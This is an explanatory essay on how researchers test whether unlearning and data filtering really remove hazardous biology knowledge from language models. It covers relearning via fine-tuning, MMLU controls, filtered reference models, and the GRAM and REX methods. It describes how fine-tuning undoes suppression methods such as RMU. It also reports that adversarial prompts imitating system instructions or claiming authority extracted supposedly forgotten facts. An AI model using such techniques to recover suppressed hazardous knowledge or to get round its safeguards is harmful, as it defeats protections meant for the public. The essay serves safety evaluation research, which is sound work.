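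Fine-tuning on the forget corpus can't rule out that the model is learning the hazardous material again, because those papers contain it. Some of Che and colleagues' fine-tuning used WMDP's biology papers, so their highest scores may partly reflect new learning, though probably not much. For every unlearning method that left the model usable, fine-tuning raised the score by more than 30 percentage points, or over 380 questions. The fine-tuning used at most 128 examples, so the model would have had to learn about three answers from each one.

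None of these designs addresses the objection about format. To address it, a tester has to score the recovered model in several ways and read some of its output.

### MMLU as a control

The researcher who tested the six Llama-3-8B-Instruct models also fine-tuned them on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and measured both exams before and after. Arithmetic can't teach virology, so any biology that reappears should have been there already:

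| Method | WMDP-Bio before (%) | WMDP-Bio after (%) | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 65.3 | 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 | 44.3 | 54.7 | 57.1 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 | 40.4 | 47.3 | 41.1 |
| GradDiff | 26.4 | 54.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 |

MMLU serves as a control. With training, the RMU model's WMDP-Bio score rose by 41 points while its MMLU score fell by three, so the training removed something that had been suppressing performance on hazardous biology in particular. The GradDiff model's scores rose by 28 points on WMDP-Bio and 30 on MMLU. It had scored at about chance on both exams, and the training apparently repaired general damage to the model. Without the MMLU scores, GradDiff would look like another case of targeted suppression.

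The researcher treats the GradDiff result as confounded for this reason. It is still evidence that the knowledge was not removed, because school arithmetic supplied neither the law nor the biology that came back. The control rules out the idea that GradDiff's low WMDP-Bio score showed anything specific about biology.

Smaller recoveries are harder to interpret, because a model that has lost its hazardous knowledge could still score between about 40% and 46% from clues in the questions alone. The final scores for IDK-AP and NPO-ILU are in that range, NPO's is just above it, and RMU's, at 69.5%, is far above it.

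The models' written explanations lower the estimate further. After cancelling the shift in activations, the researcher took the questions on which a model's choice had changed and checked whether its explanation supported the correct answer. For RMU, 40% of the explanations supported the correct answer, 23% didn't support the letter chosen, and 37% were contradictory or incoherent. For ILU-RMU, 47% looked genuine.

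For comparison, only 60% to 63% of the explanations looked genuine on questions that the same two models had answered correctly throughout, so unlearning had damaged their writing in general. The samples were small, and a model that picks the right answer for a bad reason may still know something useful. Even so, the 26-point rise on the exam probably overstates how much usable knowledge came back.

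### Recovery by prompting alone

Most of these tests change the model, which ordinary chatbot users can't do. Microsoft Research's post *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026) describes a study in which strategic prompts alone recovered information. The study used invented authors, not hazardous facts.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, the paper behind the post, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct about TOFU's 200 authors, then used four methods, including RMU and NPO, to make it forget two of them. Several methods scored above 0.91 out of 1 on a standard measure of forgetting. A second AI model then rewrote the 40 questions about those two authors, trying again when a version failed, and a third judged whether the replies revealed the answers. Between 72.8% and 84.3% of the replies did, compared with 87.5% before unlearning.

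*AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the study, adds that multiple-choice prompts recovered the least, from 45% to 70%. Prompts that included a claim of authority or imitated system instructions averaged 86.6%. If hazardous biology behaves the same way, a multiple-choice exam like WMDP-Bio is one of the weaker tests of what a model still knows.

There are good reasons not to apply the percentages to biology. The facts were few and recently taught. The judging model counted a reply as a success if it scored above 0.2 for leakage, and people who checked ten replies agreed with it on seven, so its error rate could be large. The comparison with 87.5% shows how close the unlearned models came to a model with knowledge of the authors, but not how often a model never trained on them would seem to succeed. Feng and colleagues' experiment suggests that patterns in TOFU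 make some right answers guessable. Plain questions in seven other languages drew out only 2.95% of the answers, so success depended heavily on how the question was asked.

### The extra test, and whose access it matters for

The most useful addition to WMDP-Bio and MMLU is a relearning test on facts or texts that can't supply the missing answers, with both exams run again afterwards. The original model should get the same training. So should a model that never learned the material, and models trained on filtered data can fill that role. The results would then read roughly as follows:

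| WMDP-Bio after retraining | MMLU after retraining | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises towards the original model | Stays level | Suppressed hazardous knowledge |
| Rises towards the original model | Rises too | General damage, now repaired |
| Stays near the model that never learned | Stays level | Removal |
| Stays low | Falls | Retraining damaged the model, so the test is void |

One run that ends in the third row isn't enough to show that the knowledge is gone. The tester should try several training settings, because some unlearning methods make fine-tuning harder without removing the knowledge, and should score written answers as well as multiple-choice ones. Even then, the result would be evidence rather than proof, because someone may later find a better way to extract the knowledge.

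This test matters most when people outside the developer's control can alter the model, such as those who download open weights, steal closed ones, or use a service that lets customers fine-tune a model. Suppression that 16 training steps can undo gives hardly any protection against them.

Suppressing the knowledge may be enough when people can only type prompts. Deeb and Roger accept that safety doesn't strictly require removal, but point out that nobody can try every possible prompt. Fine-tuning can give a cautious estimate of what prompts could recover. Che and colleagues tested 65 models, most of them saved at different stages of training with the eight methods. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompts on 64 of the models, and at least as much as a private prompting method from the UK AI Security Institute on 60.

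The estimate can be much too high for a model that stays on the developer's servers. Representation Rerouting's model reached 66% when the researchers could modify it, but only 28% with their best prompt. A developer could make a reasonable case for offering that model through a chat service, but not for publishing its weights.

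## What do models that never learned the material show?

Language models trained without texts on hazardous biology still score about 35% on the harder multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio, but about 25% when they answer without seeing the options. Their MMLU scores are less than two points below that of a matching model trained on the full data. These results are the best available guide to how a model scores when it never learned the hazardous material, so they are a fairer target for unlearning than 25% on WMDP-Bio and an unchanged MMLU score.

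Comparing two models that differ only in their training texts can help show whether a model is answering from leftover knowledge or from clues in the questions, and whether it is recovering old knowledge or learning something new.

### Filtering the training data in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues trained a family of such models from scratch for *Deep Ignorance*. Each has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text, and the last 50 billion were a mixture with more high-quality and specialised writing. All the models had the same architecture and settings. The filtered models trained on a little of their text twice to make up for what the filter had removed.

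The filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that an AI model picked from WMDP's forget corpus. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data. Any other document can go on to the second stage, a small language model called ModernBERT. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents to recognise hazardous biology. The blocklist would flag a news report that names two viruses, but the second stage should let it through.

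The strong filter uses the blocklist alone and deletes every document that fails it, which came to 8.4% of the general text and 9.4% of the final mixture. The weak filter treats the general text in the same way but gives documents in the final mixture a second chance with ModernBERT, so it deleted only 5.0% of them. The two filters therefore differ only in the last eleventh of the training. O'Brien and colleagues also tried the other combinations:

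| Filter on general text | Filter on final mixture | WMDP-Bio, 868 robust questions (%) | WMDP-Bio, cloze (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist (the strong filter) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Blocklist | Both stages (the weak filter) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Both stages | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 |

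All four filtered models score within the margin of error of chance (25%) on the cloze questions, so they seem to have almost none of the knowledge that the exam tests. They still score 34% to 37% on the robust multiple-choice questions, probably because general biology and clues in the options help. The strong filter removed only 42% of the above-chance score on these questions, and the weak filter removed 50%. Since even models that never learned the material stay above chance, there is more reason to suspect that unlearning a model down to chance also disrupts how it processes the questions.

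A direct comparison by O'Brien and colleagues supports this. They treated their unfiltered model with Circuit Breaking (called Representation Rerouting in Che and colleagues' results), which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. The treated model scored slightly lower than the filtered ones on multiple choice but slightly higher on the cloze questions. Judged by multiple choice alone, it would seem to know less than models trained without the material.

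Filtering lowered MMLU scores only slightly. The drop was largest, about 1.7 points, for the two models whose final mixture went through the blocklist alone, which suggests that deleting too much scientific writing late in training does some harm. But the models also differed for reasons unrelated to biology. On LAMBADA, the last-word test, they scored 47% without filtering, 47% with the strong filter and 54% with the weak one. With only one model for each combination, a difference of a point or two on MMLU could easily have a similar cause.

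O'Brien and colleagues also split MMLU into 53 subjects far from the filtered material and a small biology group, and found only minor effects on either. They left virology and medical genetics out of both groups because these subjects overlap with WMDP-Bio. The split therefore doesn't show how much introductory virology a model would keep if it had never learned the hazardous material, which would help interpret RMU's collapse in that subject.

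### What later training brings back

In relearning tests, unlearned models often regained most of their lost score within a few steps, even when the training text had nothing to do with biology. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on Wikitext for more than 10,000 steps, the models' WMDP-Bio scores did not change. The same training quickly undid Circuit Breaking. This is good evidence that harmless text doesn't teach the answers, and that a large recovery after such training therefore comes from knowledge the model already had.

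Fine-tuning on WMDP's own biology papers raised the filtered models' scores, as expected, since the papers contain the material. But after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered model. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues report that the model with Circuit Breaking returned to the unfiltered level after only a small amount of this training. They also fine-tuned on 80,000 of the most suspect documents that the filter had removed, which raised the scores less than the papers did.

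They describe the filtered models as resistant to such training but not immune to it. Anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands more, so the main obstacle is collecting enough expert text. It is unknown how hard that would be for truly dangerous material, because WMDP's papers are a fairly harmless substitute for it.

When O'Brien and colleagues altered the filtered models' activations, using a change tuned on 32 separate questions, the multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far but the cloze scores did not. They suspect that the models had picked up general tricks for multiple-choice exams. A rise in an unlearned model's multiple-choice score could have the same explanation, so a tester should check the cloze score before concluding that the model has recovered knowledge.

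### Anthropic's 33% reduction

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one on all the data and one on what a classifier had let through. Both models in a pair saw the same number of examples. The hazard test was a set of WMDP questions, with some solved examples in the prompt, and filtering lowered the score from 33.7% to 30.8%. The reported reduction of 33% is the above-chance share:

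(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The percentage is large for a drop of under three points because the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to lose. Each score has a published margin of 0.4 points, which is too narrow to include the variation from the choice of questions. That variation alone has a standard error of about 0.8 points, even if the test used all 3,668 WMDP questions. The share could therefore be quite far from a third on a new set of questions. The remaining 5.8 points above chance are also hard to interpret, because O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that a model with no knowledge of the material would still score some of them.

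Chen and colleagues tested retained abilities with MMLU, a separate score for its chemistry and biology questions, a mathematics test, and measures of how well the model predicted ordinary prose and computer code. None of these dropped significantly at the filter setting they chose. The chemistry and biology score fell most when the filter was too aggressive, which fits the pattern in unlearning, where the damage is worst in subjects closest to the target. They chose the setting after seeing a range of results on the same tests, so the trade-off may look slightly better than it is.

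It is hard to judge a filter in advance. The researchers compared several classifiers on documents written by an AI model, and the most accurate was Claude 3.5 Sonnet given a written definition of harmful content. It was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a small fine-tuned classifier had flagged. Models trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the hazard test than models trained on unfiltered data, and the small classifier worked better alone. Real web pages probably differ too much from the artificial documents for a classifier's accuracy on those documents to predict how well it filters training data.

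### Removing words instead of whole documents

A gardening article may contain a single sentence about food poisoning. A document filter must keep or delete the whole article, whereas a token filter can remove just that sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested token filtering on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. These models were too small to show much dangerous ability, so Rathi and Radford tried to keep them from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology.

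They compared two ways of handling a flagged token. In loss masking, the model still reads the token but is not trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees it. Across a range of filter settings, token filtering reduced the model's performance in medicine as much as document filtering did, and reduced its performance in biology less.

The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical licensing or entrance exams. To test what the models retained, Rathi and Radford divided MMLU into biology, other science and mathematics, and everything else. Token filtering lowered the biology score slightly and didn't change the other two. They counted virology as medicine, so it was among the subjects they wanted the model to lose. In written answers to common health questions, the model trained with document filtering did somewhat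 worse than an unfiltered one, while the models trained with token filtering often wrote irrelevant or false answers, including one that described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

The multiple-choice scores barely showed this difference. On the Indian medical entrance exam, models with either type of filter scored about at chance, and such scores can't show which of two models has less knowledge. Rathi and Radford needed a measure that could still distinguish between these models.

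### Measuring ignorance in training compute

A language model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts the next token. If the model assigns probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −log p, and the loss on a collection of texts is the average over all their tokens. The correct token typically gets a probability of about 14% at a loss of 2.0 and about 8% at a loss of 2.5.

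Those numbers are hard to compare between subjects, because some kinds of text are more predictable than others. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, convert them into a compute ratio, which measures how much of an ordinary model's training would produce the same loss:

CR(M, D) = L⁻¹(ℓ(M, D)) / L⁻¹(ℓ(B, D))

Here M is the model being tested, D is a set of texts from one subject that M hasn't trained on, and ℓ is a model's loss on D. B is a baseline model trained on all the data. L(s) is a smooth curve fitted to B's progress, and it gives B's loss on D after s training steps. Its inverse, L⁻¹, gives the number of steps that corresponds to a given loss.

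Suppose the baseline's loss on virology papers follows the invented curve L(s) = 5 × s^(−0.1), which gives a final loss of 1.99 after 10,000 training steps. If a filtered model has a loss of 2.51 on the same papers, the baseline reached that loss after 1,000 steps, so the compute ratio is 1,000 / 10,000, or 0.1. A loss only 5% above the baseline's final loss would give a ratio of 1.05⁻¹⁰, or about 0.61, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in training. An ideal model would have a ratio of at least 1 on every subject it should keep and 0 on every subject it should lack.

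Rathi and Radford make a similar calculation but use a curve drawn through baseline models of different sizes. Their 1.8-billion-parameter models trained with document filtering and token removal both scored at about chance on the entrance exam. An unfiltered model would match the document-filtered model's loss on medical text with about 1/30 of the compute, and the token-removal model's loss with less than 1/7,000.

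Loss has other advantages over accuracy. Every token contributes to it, so a modest collection of papers supplies far more measurements than 1,273 questions, and there are no answer options to give clues. It also works on models too small to beat guessing on an exam. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller models, even without filtering, were too weak for exam scores to show whether filtering had any effect.

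Average loss on virology papers understates specialist ignorance because most of the words are ordinary English, much as MMLU's average dilutes a drop in virology scores. When Roland and colleagues compared individual tokens, the extra loss was concentrated on a few technical ones. Loss also measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it can help someone, and suppressed knowledge can raise it as easily as missing knowledge can. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, RMU gave a much higher initial loss on medical text than filtering did. But at the largest model size, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much fine-tuning text as the RMU model to catch up with the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model, so document filtering was not much more durable than RMU by this measure.

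### Modules that a developer can switch off

Filtering produces one model that lacks the knowledge. A developer who also wants versions for approved virologists, security specialists or nuclear engineers needs a separate training run for each. Roland and colleagues propose gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) as a way to produce all of these versions in a single run.

GRAM adds a few small modules to each layer of an ordinary model, one for each sensitive field. When the model trains on a virology paper, the main network and the virology module process it together. Training on the paper always updates the virology module but updates the main network only some of the time, half the time in the most realistic experiment. General text always updates the main network. As a result, most of what is specific to virology ends up in the virology module, which the developer can delete or keep depending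 on who will use the model.

Roland and colleagues first tried this on two million simple children's stories written by an AI model, treating four topics, such as alien encounters, as the knowledge to separate. They compared GRAM with filtering and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text. These are the compute ratios:

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after brief fine-tuning |
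|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

A model that has never read a story about aliens still has a ratio of 0.78, because such a story is mostly the same simple English as any other, which the model has learned. Compared with filtering, GRAM's ratios of 0.77 before fine-tuning and 0.86 after it are as low as anyone could expect, whereas the MaxEnt model regained nearly everything after fine-tuning.

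They then trained models with 800 million parameters on web pages, computer code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again came close to filtering on all the measures. Training it took a fifth of the compute needed for the five filtered models it replaced. Most of MaxEnt's effect again disappeared after fine-tuning.

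### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The filtering experiments all used models far smaller than the leading ones, so it matters whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. As size increased, the filtered models fell further behind those trained on unfiltered text on the removed subjects, while the gap on retained subjects stayed small. GRAM followed the same trend. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering became more effective with size, up to 1.8 billion parameters.

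Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on specialist text mainly by learning how language works, which a filtered model can learn from other sources. A larger model already knows how language works, so more of its improvement comes from the specialist facts that the filter removed.

This trend is encouraging, but it isn't direct evidence about hazardous biology, because these models kept virology and had cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp removed. The filtered models also became harder to fine-tune as their size increased, but the fine-tuning text stayed at about half a million tokens per subject. That is about a fifth of what the smallest baseline model had read on each subject and only 0.2% of what the largest had read, so some increase in resistance was to be expected. The two largest sizes also had only one run each.

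Roland and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only loss. They don't know whether the trend continues in the largest commercial models, or whether later training to follow instructions would strengthen or weaken the separation. They also write that if an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with a wanted one, clean separation "may be impossible regardless of method". Hazardous biology is a likely case, because vaccine research and weapons research draw on much of the same virology.

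### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

GRAM has to be part of the original training, whereas REX, Jin and colleagues' method for moving hazardous biology into removable parts, starts from a finished model. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small networks called experts and a router that sends each token to a few of them. REX adds eight experts to every layer, copied from those the router uses more for hazardous text than for general text. In further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text only the old ones, while the router learns to route the two kinds of text separately. Jin and colleagues then delete the new experts and finish with the light round of RMU.

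Jin and colleagues report that a procedure that includes deleting some of the model's experts lowered Qwen3.5's WMDP-Bio score from 83.2% to 32.4%. Putting the deleted experts back raised it to 80.8%, so a developer could keep a full version for approved users. They also report that deleting the experts changed the MMLU score by less than three points, from 80.1% to 77.2%. But the untouched model had scored 82.4%, so the whole procedure lowered the MMLU score by 5.2 points.

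The further training on general instructions that had partly restored these models' biology and health scores also raised their WMDP-Bio scores:

| Model | WMDP-Bio, original (%) | After REX (%) | After REX and further training (%) | After RMU (%) | After RMU and further training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 37.4 | 82.0 |
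| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 29.2 | 60.8 |

REX held up much better than RMU under further training, but the comparison favours REX because Jin and colleagues kept the new experts attached during that training and deleted them afterwards. A developer can do this, but someone who downloads the public version can't, so the table doesn't show how well that version would resist outside fine-tuning.

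The result also isn't equivalent to never having learned the material. Intern-S2's score rose by 25 points after training that contained no life science, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models didn't improve at all after training on unrelated text. Much of Intern-S2's knowledge had evidently stayed outside the new experts, since deleting them lowered its score only to 64.3%. The RMU step that followed produced the rest of the drop, which may be why the score recovered so much.

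### Where filtering falls short as a reference

A filtered model can still learn hazardous material from documents that its filter misses. In *Deep Ignorance*, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a labelled test set, but most of that set consisted of scientific papers and AI-written variations on them, so the rate may be lower for other web text. Roland and colleagues tested filtering with labels on only half of the training text, and the unlabelled half went through unchecked. The filtered model's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85, close to that of a model trained on everything. GRAM reached 0.60 with the same labels, apparently because unlabelled virology also tends to change the module that already specialises in virology. Rathi and Radford found that even a small increase in a good classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective, and they warn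 that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

A filter can also remove too much. The blocklist deleted 8.4% of the general text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter with a more lenient threshold would have deleted only 0.9%. Most of the difference was probably harmless biology and medicine, so the strongly filtered model missed more than the hazardous material. If that model is the standard, an unlearning method could remove some harmless knowledge without being penalized.

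A model may still be able to work out some of the answers from the data that remains after filtering. Rathi and Radford point out that a classifier picks out text about a subject, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model better at it. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had no instruction training and scored only about 45% on MMLU, so their results give little idea of how far a stronger model could get by reasoning from general biology. A leading model that had never learned the material might score well above 35% on the robust questions.

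Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it receives later. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored near chance on 1,000 new questions drawn from the abstracts of WMDP's biology papers, but they scored almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract. Adding Circuit Breaking to a filtered model prevented this improvement, until fine-tuning undid the protection. A low WMDP-Bio score is therefore little reassurance about a model that can search the web, even if the model really lacks the knowledge being tested.

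WMDP-Bio and MMLU can't test biological models that work with genetic sequences instead of text, so these models need their own reference point. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes the Evo models, whose developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data. The models were initially poor at predicting the effects of mutations in those viruses, but according to the paper, the field has no evaluation framework comparable to those for language models.

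The greatest practical obstacle is the cost of training a reference model. Running the filter added less than 1% to the computation in *Deep Ignorance*, but the reference model takes a full training run. Nobody outside the developer can produce one for Zephyr-7B or Qwen3.5, because that would require the original training data as well as the money. Researchers can avoid this by using the public models from *Deep Ignorance*. They could apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and compare its WMDP-Bio and MMLU scores, before and after fine-tuning, with those of its filtered counterparts.
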